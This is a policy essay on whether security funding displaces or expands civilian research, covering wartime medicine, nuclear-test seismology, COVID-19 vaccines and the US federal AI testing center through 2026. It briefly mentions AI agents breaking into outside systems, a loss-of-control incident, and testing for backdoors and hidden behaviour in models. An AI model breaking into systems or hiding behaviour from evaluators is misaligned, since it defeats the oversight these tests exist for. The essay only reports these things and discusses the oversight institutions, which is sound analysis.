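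American anthrax research grew after 2001 in both funding and number of papers. But part of the money went to guards and cameras, and some of the samples that other scientists might have used were gone. The number of papers per million dollars fell from 17 to three. Even if the rules caused only a fraction of that fall, a budget table would not show it.

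## Wartime medicine, nuclear test detection and COVID-19

Security money has sometimes greatly expanded civilian science. The best American examples are medical research during the Second World War, the seismology the Pentagon funded to detect nuclear tests, and the COVID-19 vaccines. These examples need the same scrutiny as the complaints about biodefense, because a field can grow for reasons unrelated to its sponsor and because people remember successes like penicillin better than the projects that failed.

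### Medical research in the Second World War

Before 1940 the US government funded very little research outside agriculture. In 1941 it created the Committee on Medical Research as part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organized civilian scientists for the war. The Army and Navy brought their medical problems to the committee, which invited universities, companies and hospitals to propose research. Panels of leading scientists and military officers graded the proposals. The committee then managed the projects closely, calling investigators together, circulating their progress reports and ending work that no longer fitted its priorities. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) puts the total cost at $21.3 million, or about $400 million in 2024 dollars, which is what the military spent in roughly four hours of the war.

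The committee's results during the war were mixed. At the start, nobody could make enough penicillin to treat a single patient. By 1945 there was enough for all Allied troops and for civilians. The committee had expected chemical synthesis to be the more promising way to make the drug, but that effort failed. Its malaria researchers identified and synthesized more than 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute for quinine, but the military ended up relying on an existing drug.

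To find out what happened to science afterward, Gross and Sampat collected the records of all 590 contracts, including a few with other government agencies. They used software from the National Library of Medicine to assign each contract to the library's standard subject headings, such as "Burns" or "Antimalarials". They then did the same for 5.5 million scientific papers published between 1930 and 1970, and compared subjects that the committee had funded with subjects that it had not. In simplified notation, their model is:

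y(m, t) = β(t) × F(m) + a(m) + d(t) + e(m, t)

Here y is the number of papers on subject m in year t, on a scale close to a logarithm. F is one if the committee had any contract on the subject and zero otherwise. a(m) accounts for lasting differences in size between subjects, d(t) accounts for changes that affected every subject in a given year, and e(m, t) is whatever is left over. The quantity of interest, β(t), measures how much more the funded subjects had grown since 1930 than the unfunded ones.

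Gross and Sampat estimated this separately for subjects above and below the median number of papers in the 1930s, which they call "existing" and "new" subjects, though many of the new ones had a few papers before the war. The approximate sizes come from the chart in *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), a summary by NBER, the research organization that issued the paper.

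| | New subjects | Existing subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Extra growth before the war | Little | Steady |
| Largest lead over unfunded subjects | About 100%, early 1950s | About 40%, in 1946 |
| Lead in 1970 | About 60% | Just under 20%, close to the 1940 level |

The result for new subjects is more convincing, because they were not pulling ahead before the committee existed. In a typical year before the war, scientists published no papers on penicillin. They published 450 a year at the wartime peak and about 150 a year afterward. Existing subjects were already growing, so some of their wartime lead may have come without the committee, and that lead did not last. Not every wartime subject flourished; research on antimalarial drugs rose sharply during the war and then fell back.

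Although the military wanted treatments quickly, basic research in the new subjects grew more than clinical research in the long run, by 40 to 50% compared with 25 to 30%. Gross and Sampat got these figures by classifying papers by the journals that published them. Other ways of classifying papers changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Scientists who tried to solve a practical problem often found that nobody understood the underlying biology, and some of them went on studying it after 1945.

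The effects also reached patients. Drug categories in which the committee had worked produced one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other categories, and antibiotics do not account for all of the difference. This estimate is less secure than those for papers because it relies on only 46 categories, of which 25 had any new drugs. By the early 1950s, coverage of the funded subjects in a leading medical textbook had grown 20 to 30% more than coverage of other subjects. The same economists also studied patents from the whole wartime research agency and found effects that lasted through the 1970s, according to ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023).

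The effects might instead have arisen because war draws scientists to military problems even without a funding agency, or because NIH later favored the same subjects. To test the first explanation, Gross and Sampat repeated the analysis for the medical problems of the First World War, when the government had no directed program of medical research, and found little effect. To test the second, they accounted for whether NIH later funded a subject, and the results did not change. The effects were also larger in subjects that received more of the committee's money, as one would expect if the money mattered.

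But none of these checks rules out displacement. Suppose two subjects each produce 100 papers a year and the committee funds one of them. If scientists who write 20 papers a year move to the funded subject, it produces 120 and the other produces 80. The funded subject then leads by 50%, although the total is still 200. The total number of biomedical papers had stagnated before 1945 and then grew rapidly, which suggests that scientists did more than switch subjects, though Gross and Sampat do not credit the committee with all of that growth. Scientists also combined wartime discoveries with subjects that the committee had never funded, which narrows the gap between funded and unfunded subjects and makes the committee's effect look smaller than it was.

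Wartime research could displace little civilian medical funding because there was little of it. In 1935 NIH received $1 million for research in its own laboratories, which was then a windfall. Its announced priorities included cancer, heart disease, leprosy and Rocky Mountain spotted fever, and few of the subjects it listed became military priorities. Private foundations also paid for medical research, but on a small scale. The loss of scientists' time must have been more serious, since many of the country's best medical scientists spent several years on problems that the Army and Navy had chosen. After the war, however, they could return to their own work with new drugs and techniques.

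Some accounts of the program give it too much credit. For each year from 1939 to 1946, Gross and Sampat list the five new subjects that later attracted the most papers. The committee had some connection with 18 of those 40 subjects, although its projects produced fewer than 1% of the period's papers. A connection could mean only later support. DDT is on the list, for example, but a Swiss chemist discovered in 1939, before the committee existed, that it kills insects.

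When the government closed the committee in 1945, the Public Health Service took over its forty-odd open contracts, and NIH's program of grants to outside scientists grew from them. This transfer probably did as much for civilian science as any single discovery. NIH modeled its review panels on the wartime ones. (The microbiologists who protested in 2005 were counting grants from the successors to those panels.) Unlike the committee, NIH let scientists choose their own topics. A military program had become a civilian one, with its own budget and different priorities.

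### A seismograph network for a test ban

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so a ban on underground tests needed a reliable way to tell the two apart, which seismologists did not yet have. Seismologists worked at only a few tens of institutions worldwide, and outsiders rarely saw the paper records kept there. After an expert panel reported in 1959, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) began a research program called Vela, which included Vela Uniform for underground explosions.

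Few fields of science have grown so fast. These figures are not adjusted for inflation and come from the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs* and *Research Support History*.

| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Federal support for seismology | $10,000 |
| 1957 | Federal support for seismology | $500,000 |
| 1961 | Federal support for seismology | almost $30 million |
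| 1967 | Federal support for earthquake research, about half of it engineering | $7.4 million |
| 1970 | ARPA's seismic research | $31 million |
| 1979 | ARPA's seismic research | $8 million |
| 1982 | ARPA's seismic research | $18 million |

The increase after 1957 is so large that the exact counterfactual hardly matters. Federal spending grew by an average of about 16% a year between 1930 and 1957, and at that rate it would have reached roughly $0.9 million in 1961. Even if Vela had displaced all of that, the displacement rate would have been only about 0.03.

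Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. In *Vela Uniform*, a summary of a conference talk, Bates reported that the program had started at $10 million and was by then spending about $66 million a year, more than twice the 1961 total in the table. Vela also paid for work on tunneling and on-site inspection, which may explain part of the difference. The sharp drop in 1967 may not reflect a cut of that size, because the 1967 figure covers research on earthquakes and seems to leave out most of the work on detecting explosions, since ARPA alone was spending $31 million three years later. Seismologists did lose support in the 1970s, when ARPA's budget fell by about three-quarters before recovering.

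Vela's most useful product for civilian science was the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network. Each station had six seismometers, three for short-period waves and three for long-period waves. In each set, one instrument measured vertical motion and two measured horizontal motion. A crystal clock kept the records synchronized. The instruments marked the beginning and end of every record with a calibration pulse, so a seismologist could compare the size of the same wave in Peru and Japan. Technicians in Washington copied the records onto microfilm and distributed them to researchers.

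With stations on every side of an earthquake, seismologists could work out which way the ground had slipped. Because the two sides of a fault slide past each other, the first wave pushes the ground away from the source in some directions and pulls it back in others. About 20% of such readings were inconsistent before the network, but fewer than 1% were with its data. The readings became important evidence for the new theory of plate tectonics. They showed that the sea floor along certain fractures moves in the direction the theory predicted, which was the opposite of what geologists had assumed. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located, and the precision of the locations, rose three- to fivefold during the 1960s.

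The Pentagon funded the network, but civilians built and ran it. The Coast and Geodetic Survey, part of the Commerce Department, managed it with advice from a National Research Council committee. Most of the 123 original stations went to institutions that already studied earthquakes or seemed likely to start. Vela contributed about $9 million, which was roughly matched by more than $2.7 million from American institutions and perhaps more than $6.5 million from foreign ones. Some of these partners might have bought seismographs anyway. But foreign universities and observatories seem unlikely to have paid for a network whose records they could not see, and openness was probably a condition of having stations in so many countries. The Air Force ran separate monitoring operations.

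The network nearly failed once the Pentagon lost interest. It was complete by 1967 and cost less than $1 million a year to run. Then the defense money stopped, and the civilian agency in charge did not get enough to replace it. The NSF contributed $283,500 a year. The Interior Department removed the network from the US Geological Survey's budget request for 1976, and the White House budget office did the same for 1977. By then, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance or calibration visit. The National Academies' panel asked for at least $860,000 a year, about 7% of what ARPA spent on seismic research in 1976.

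University seismologists had a related problem with research funding. ARPA gave them around $6 million a year until 1983, but later put more of its budget into computers and monitoring systems. In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to set up a separate program for university research, which awarded about $3.3 million a year from 1993 to 1996. The program's funding was so unstable that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. Test detection still had the same purpose, but the work was moving from science to engineering, which private companies were better placed to do.

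### Vaccines and masks in the COVID-19 pandemic

Two vaccines that prevented more than 90% of COVID-19 cases in trials were ready within a year of the virus's discovery. Several government programs with roots in biodefense helped make that possible. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) recounts that research at NIH after the 2003 SARS outbreak allowed scientists there to quickly identify the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, as the target for a vaccine. NIAID, which had SARS on its biodefense list, then worked with Moderna on a vaccine.

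Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule carrying instructions that the patient's cells use to make the spike protein. In 2013, when Moderna had no product on the market, DARPA awarded it up to $25 million for messenger RNA research. The agency wanted a way to protect soldiers against unfamiliar diseases without waiting years for a conventional vaccine. Sharfstein and Lurie also credit the search for better influenza vaccines, which officials funded because they feared a pandemic.

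The money for large trials and factories came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006 to develop and buy drugs and vaccines against deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks. Few companies will build a factory for a vaccine that may fail or never be needed, so BARDA could share the cost in advance and promise to buy the result. In April 2020 it committed up to $483 million to Moderna's vaccine. A month later the health and defense departments set up Operation Warp Speed, which supported several vaccines at once. Holtzman (2021), whose commentary *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* is otherwise scathing about the American response, credits the program with setting strict trial standards that companies had to meet before applying for approval.

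How much of this depended on security money is debatable. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took no American money to develop their vaccine, which regulators authorized a week before Moderna's. But the companies had a US order worth $1.95 billion, and they used a version of the spike protein that researchers at NIH and elsewhere had worked out on related coronaviruses. For the first vaccine, at least, the case that the earlier research mattered is therefore stronger than the case that BARDA's development contracts did. BARDA and Warp Speed probably mattered more for the number of vaccines and the speed of production. Worry about natural influenza, rather than terrorism, also motivated much of the relevant funding.

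The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, is a much less favorable example for biodefense. The New York Times reported in March 2021 that for most of the previous decade the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million on anthrax vaccine from a single company, Emergent BioSolutions. The stockpile had distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and officials never replaced most of them. In early March 2020 the health department had about 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks, just over 1% of the 3.5 billion masks it estimated the country would need in a severe pandemic lasting a year.

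At a dollar each, replacing the 85 million respirators would have cost $85 million, or about four months' spending on anthrax vaccine. Officials might have spent any savings on drugs for smallpox or radiation sickness instead, so this doesn't prove that the vaccine displaced the masks. Even 85 million masks would have been far too few. But the stockpile's managers had to choose within a fixed budget, and they put defense against a repeat of the 2001 anthrax letters ahead of equipment that health workers had used in large quantities in 2009. The vaccine wasn't necessarily a waste just because no such attack came, since it was a kind of insurance, but so were the masks, and the last pandemic had happened only a decade earlier.

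Sharfstein and Lurie trace this preference to the law. In 2004, a year after SARS, Congress set aside billions of dollars for medical countermeasures, but only against threats that the Department of Homeland Security judged terrorists might use. Attention to natural pandemics came a year later, after avian influenza made headlines. They know the system from inside (Lurie ran the federal preparedness office under President Obama), so they are well informed but also have a reason to defend its vaccine work.

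They see less crowding out than the smallpox campaign would suggest, and they deny that funding for emergency preparedness directly harmed other public health work. In their view, the mistake was to build preparedness programs on the assumption that ordinary health departments could carry out the plans. Some departments had a closet full of new computers and communications equipment for emergencies while their other divisions lost funding every year.

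Holtzman's figures partly support them. Local health departments lost more than 55,000 jobs between 2008 and 2017, but federal preparedness funding also fell, by 28% over 15 years. If preparedness had been taking money from routine services, one would expect its funding to grow as those services shrank. The 2008 recession, when states and localities cut public health budgets severely, is a more likely cause of the job losses.

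The weakness of ordinary services nevertheless reduced the value of the security program. In February 2020 the CDC sent its test for the virus to 26 health department laboratories, and 24 of them found that a component was contaminated. The country developed a vaccine in under a year, but its health departments had been shrinking for a decade. They lacked the people to trace infections and later struggled to organize vaccinations. Just before the pandemic, an international index had rated the United States the best-prepared country in the world, with 83.5 points out of 100, yet more than a million Americans died.

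### Private research and scientists' pay

These cases might be famous exceptions, but economists have also studied defense research across many industries. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in the wealthy countries of the OECD and on French firms to test whether companies spend less on research when the government pays for more of it.

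Simply comparing defense funding with private research would be misleading, because governments may fund industries that are already growing or rescue those in decline. The researchers therefore used predicted changes in defense research spending, based on what each industry could expect to receive when its country's military research budget changed. A country may raise that budget because of a war or a new government, which has little to do with how promising its aircraft or electronics companies are. If private research then rises in the industries that usually receive defense money, that money is more likely to have caused the increase.

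Moretti and colleagues found crowding in. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6% increase in research that companies paid for themselves. A 2019 version of the paper put the effect of defense research at 4.3%, according to ITIF (2019). The effect in dollars depends on how much companies already spend. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $300 million, an extra $10 million from the government brings about $15 million to $18 million from the companies. If the companies spend only $50 million, the same $10 million brings at most $3 million.

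The result is encouraging for supporters of security funding, but it concerns company spending. Companies can keep their research secret and usually choose problems that lead to products, so more private research does not necessarily mean more civilian safety work.

Higher spending can also reflect higher prices, since Goolsbee found that defense budgets push up scientists' pay. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about his findings, reports that defense money had a major effect on the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not on the pay of mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay for both groups, so the difference points to the defense budget as the cause.

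A hypothetical field shows how this can affect civilian work. The field has 1,000 specialists, all in civilian jobs paying $200,000 each, for a total of $200 million. A new security program then gets $50 million to hire from the field. If nobody new can enter, employers now have $250 million to spend on the same 1,000 people, and pay rises to $250,000. The security program can afford 200 of them, and civilian employers can afford only 800. The displacement rate is zero when measured in money, because the civilian budget is still $200 million, but one when measured in people, because each person the program hired left a civilian job.

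Now suppose universities have time to train 250 more specialists. The $50 million pays for all of them at the old salary, and the civilian side loses nobody. Real fields lie between these extremes, and they move toward the second as students choose subjects where they see jobs. ARPA supported university seismology for more than two decades, long enough to train new seismologists. A program that must show results in a year will mostly hire people who already do the work.

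Goolsbee's findings are compatible with those of Moretti and colleagues, though they seem to conflict. Some of the extra private spending that Moretti and colleagues measured could have gone on higher pay for the same scientists. Higher pay can't account for all of the increase, because they also found that the private research induced by defense money raised productivity, and companies do not become more productive by paying the same people more for the same work. Even after Goolsbee's correction for wages, the benefit of research spending would still be substantial.

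### Would civilian money have done more?

Critics of military funding can accept all of this and still object that the same money would have achieved more if spent on civilian programs. The studies of wartime medicine and defense research do not test this objection, because neither compared a defense program with a civilian program of equal size. Gross and Sampat compared funded research topics with unfunded ones, and Moretti and colleagues compared more government money with less.

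In seismology, the objection is largely right about value for money. ARPA and its partners spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, of which about $9 million, or 4%, went to the worldwide network. The network didn't need a military sponsor, since its instruments required little further development and a civilian agency managed it. A civilian program with $202 million could have built the same network and had more than $190 million left for earthquake research, although ARPA's grants to universities did pay for some of that research.

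But nobody was offering civilian seismologists $202 million. In 1965 a White House committee proposed a ten-year program of earthquake research, and the government did not immediately act on its main recommendations. Congress established a national earthquake program only in 1977, six years after a destructive earthquake in California, and initially authorized $55 million. Meanwhile, two successive budgets left out the network, which needed less than $1 million a year. Civilian funding would probably have achieved more per dollar, but the total would have been far smaller. The smaller total matters more for judging crowding out, because the relevant comparison is with what a government would actually have done, not with the best use it could have made of the money.

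Wartime medicine is a harder case for the critics. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and it had obvious medical uses, but no American company was making it when the war began. Money alone might not have changed that. The committee persuaded companies to take part, passed information between them and a government laboratory, settled their disputes and organized the clinical trials. Another wartime agency helped them increase production. Gross and Sampat think this kind of coordination explains much of the program's lasting effect. They also found that contracts with companies and government laboratories had larger effects than other contracts, though they covered different subjects.

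Operation Warp Speed combined a civilian health department with the Defense Department, but a civilian agency could coordinate a similar program if Congress gave it the money and authority. Governments seem to grant both more readily in an emergency and to withdraw them afterward. Work on a Zika vaccine began quickly after the 2015 outbreak, but federal funding ended when the epidemic subsided. Lasting funding is the main practical difference between NIH and the seismograph network. NIH took over the wartime contracts and later received a large budget of its own, while the agencies that inherited the network had to ask reluctant officials for money each year.

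The critics have the better argument about the stockpile. Doctors and health departments planning for the most likely emergencies would surely have bought more masks and less anthrax vaccine. The stockpile had funding, but its sponsors' idea of the threat determined how it was spent. In 1942, the Army's wish to keep soldiers alive had led to drugs that every hospital wanted, because soldiers and civilians get many of the same infections. Almost no civilian catches anthrax, so a vaccine against it has few civilian uses. A security budget is likely to do more for civilian work when the security problem is closer to the civilian one.

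How far the older successes apply today is uncertain. Gross and Sampat (2020) warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against generalizing too freely from the war. In 1941 the US government had almost no medical research program that a military one could displace, and in 1957 it was spending only half a million dollars a year on seismology. Britain and the United States set up civilian AI testing bodies before giving them a security mandate, so there was already civilian work to displace.

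## The US government's AI testing center

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and that week the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute had little time to build civilian work, since it was less than fifteen months old when Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name probably reflects a change of vocabulary more than of policy. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's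 *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

### Dropped, kept and added

*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) set out the original plan for the institute, which would help develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide testing environments for researchers studying new risks and "known impacts". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) added technical guidance for regulators on several subjects, including algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. The Commerce Department's statement on the June 2025 change lists very different tasks.

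| Subject | 2023–2024 | June 2025 mandate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Guidance for regulators | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content | Standards and guidance | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Transparency and privacy | Guidance for regulators | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Work with civil society groups | Planned | Not mentioned | Dropped |
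| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Joint testing with other agencies from late 2024 | Main focus | Kept |
| Standards for secure AI systems | Planned | Voluntary standards and guidelines | Kept |
| Testing agreements with developers | Signed in 2024 | More to follow | Kept |
| Rival countries' AI systems, including backdoors and foreign influence | Not mentioned | Evaluations | Added |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allied institutes | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation | Changed |

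Most of the dropped subjects concern ordinary users of AI and the public. In 2024 the institute's work covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The institute's later mandate does not include individual rights.

Alignment is harder to place, because neither list names it. In 2023 it would have come under "emerging AI risks". The later mandate directs the center to "demonstrable" risks, and in June 2025 a skeptic could have called loss of control speculative. That was harder to argue after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The three risks named in the mandate are only examples, so the center could study such failures without new instructions. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's models, could lead the work. He is the center's head of AI safety,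 according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. The center must also look for backdoors and other hidden behavior in adversaries' systems. A method that finds such behavior in a Chinese model should also work on an American one, so this work could help alignment research if the center publishes its methods.

Security testing doesn't seem to have pushed out the dropped subjects. The testing began under Biden, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* shows. In November 2024 the institute set up a group, TRAINS, to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks. Its first members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, and the National Security Agency (NSA). For some months, national security testing coexisted with the plans for guidance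 on discrimination.

The plans lost White House support when the presidency changed. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The new administration shared Lutnick's hostility to regulation and had little use for an institute meant to write guidance for regulators, so deregulation explains these losses better than a focus on national security does.

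Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, interpreted the new name as a shift from public accountability toward speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission continued under the new name. MacKenzie seems right about model testing, and Carvao about guidance for regulators.

It is less certain how much existing work ended. According to the Commerce Department, by October 2024 the institute had a consortium of about 280 members, signed agreements with leading companies, new guidance and software, and one completed test of an advanced model before its release. The institute planned to write guidance on discrimination, but a team may not have started writing it, so the country may mostly have lost work that the institute had not yet done.

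### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar ones in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a user with a working jailbreak could do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

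Alarm about security probably contributed to this expansion. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called it a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of rapid innovation without guardrails. The day before, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) had reported that officials were also considering having the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. Axios linked the shift to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The June 2025 mandate had already called for voluntary agreements, so some might have been signed anyway, but an administration that had dismissed safety measures would probably have pursued fewer of them without Mythos. If so, the agreements are an example of crowding in, since they gave a civilian agency access to models it had not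 been able to test before release.

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. It almost certainly had not published all of them, because NIST's total includes tests of advanced models that companies had not released. After officials stopped the center's public reports, some accounts treated all of the evaluations as published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credited the center with a "public track record" of more than forty.

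NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations it had published. At least two were public, one of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download, so testing them required no agreement and revealed no American company's secrets. Those two are 5% of the total. The true share may be higher, but clearly most of the center's work had stayed inside the government even before anyone ordered it to stop publishing. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had never provided for public transparency.

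An unpublished evaluation doesn't count as civilian safety work, even when a civilian agency does the testing, so the government learned more from the May agreements than anyone else did. That same month, the Commerce Department also removed a description of the agreements from its website without explaining why, according to Transformer.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defense of computer networks, but its third section creates a new process for examining AI models:

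1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
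4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defenses of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The government's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so that period may end well before the public launch. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

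The order also states that nothing in the third section authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models. Still, within weeks the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department did this through export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable. The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

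The order gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, joint responsibility for building the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order never mentions the center, although the center was already testing unreleased models for hacking abilities. Because the order covers only cyber capabilities, the new process does not compete with the center's work on biological and chemical weapons or with any work it might do on alignment.

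The order came with no new money, so agencies must carry it out with existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one of the main tasks, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. This makes displacement more likely than it was in biodefense, where Congress supplied billions of new dollars. Staff who build the benchmark must put off other work, though at the NSA that is probably other security work. The order also directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant programs that could pay for AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. If officials took $5 million from a program meant for studies of AI reliability, civilian safety research could lose up to that amount, but it would lose nothing if the money came from a general cybersecurity program.

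Critics of the order have focused on the NSA's role. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that outsiders cannot learn what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Agencies that approve drugs and cars publish their criteria, and courts and journalists can examine their records. She accepts that there is a reason to classify the benchmark, since an adversary who knew its contents could work out which attacks the government can detect.

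Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. The paper proposes letting federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The proposal would keep the benchmark secret and still let someone other than the NSA test its quality, though this would take some extra time.

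### The halt to publication

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The pause was to last while agencies put the order into effect, and the center would continue testing and working with the rest of the government. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing.

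This is the clearest case of security concerns reducing the center's civilian work. Hostility to regulation is a poor explanation, because a report on a DeepSeek model places no burden on any American company. There are also no reports that the leading companies asked the center to stay quiet, and OpenAI had called for a stronger center only a week earlier.

On a narrow reading, the pause has also outlasted the reason for it. The order required a testing framework within 60 days, and officials finished one in August, but the center was still not publishing in November. The pause may have held back only a few reports, since the two known DeepSeek evaluations came out seven months apart. But during the five months of the pause, AI agents broke into outside systems and several companies released stronger models, so an independent account of what the models could do would have been more useful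 than usual.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to reconsider in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's involvement and asked that the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help all other testers. He also argued that publication helps security, because the center's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models had allowed American businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese products.

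Budd's letter also shows that the order is loosely worded. He took it to mean that the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The more natural reading is that the director decides which models are covered, while all the agencies building the benchmark may share assessments "as appropriate". If that reading is right, the order left room for publication, and the officials who stopped publication went further than the text required.

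The framework that agencies wrote under the order is also secret. White House staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on August 4, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving researchers and allied governments to guess at its contents. The framework was still unreleased on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

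The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little. The White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The security case for secrecy is weaker for the framework than for the benchmark, because rules about who submits what to whom don't lose their value the way test questions do once developers can train a model on them. The White House had also shown the framework to the companies whose models it is meant to check.

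### Ten million dollars and no director

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November 8 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes the center as short of almost everything. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology modernization fund.

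Nobody has shown that security programs took money from the center. The new order had no budget for Congress to fund at the center's expense, and the center's own testing was mostly about security anyway. The administration has cut security agencies too. It has reduced CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and its latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million. CISA is one of the three bodies responsible for the new benchmark. Since the administration is cutting agencies it put in charge of AI security, it would probably have kept the civilian center small anyway.

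The turnover in the center's leadership has several causes. In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. That hostility was partly about security, since the government had labeled the company a supply chain risk after its contract dispute with the Pentagon. But a dispute with one supplier is different from deciding that civilian testing matters less. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, now also runs the center.

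Control has meanwhile moved toward the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then, Trump had made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar".

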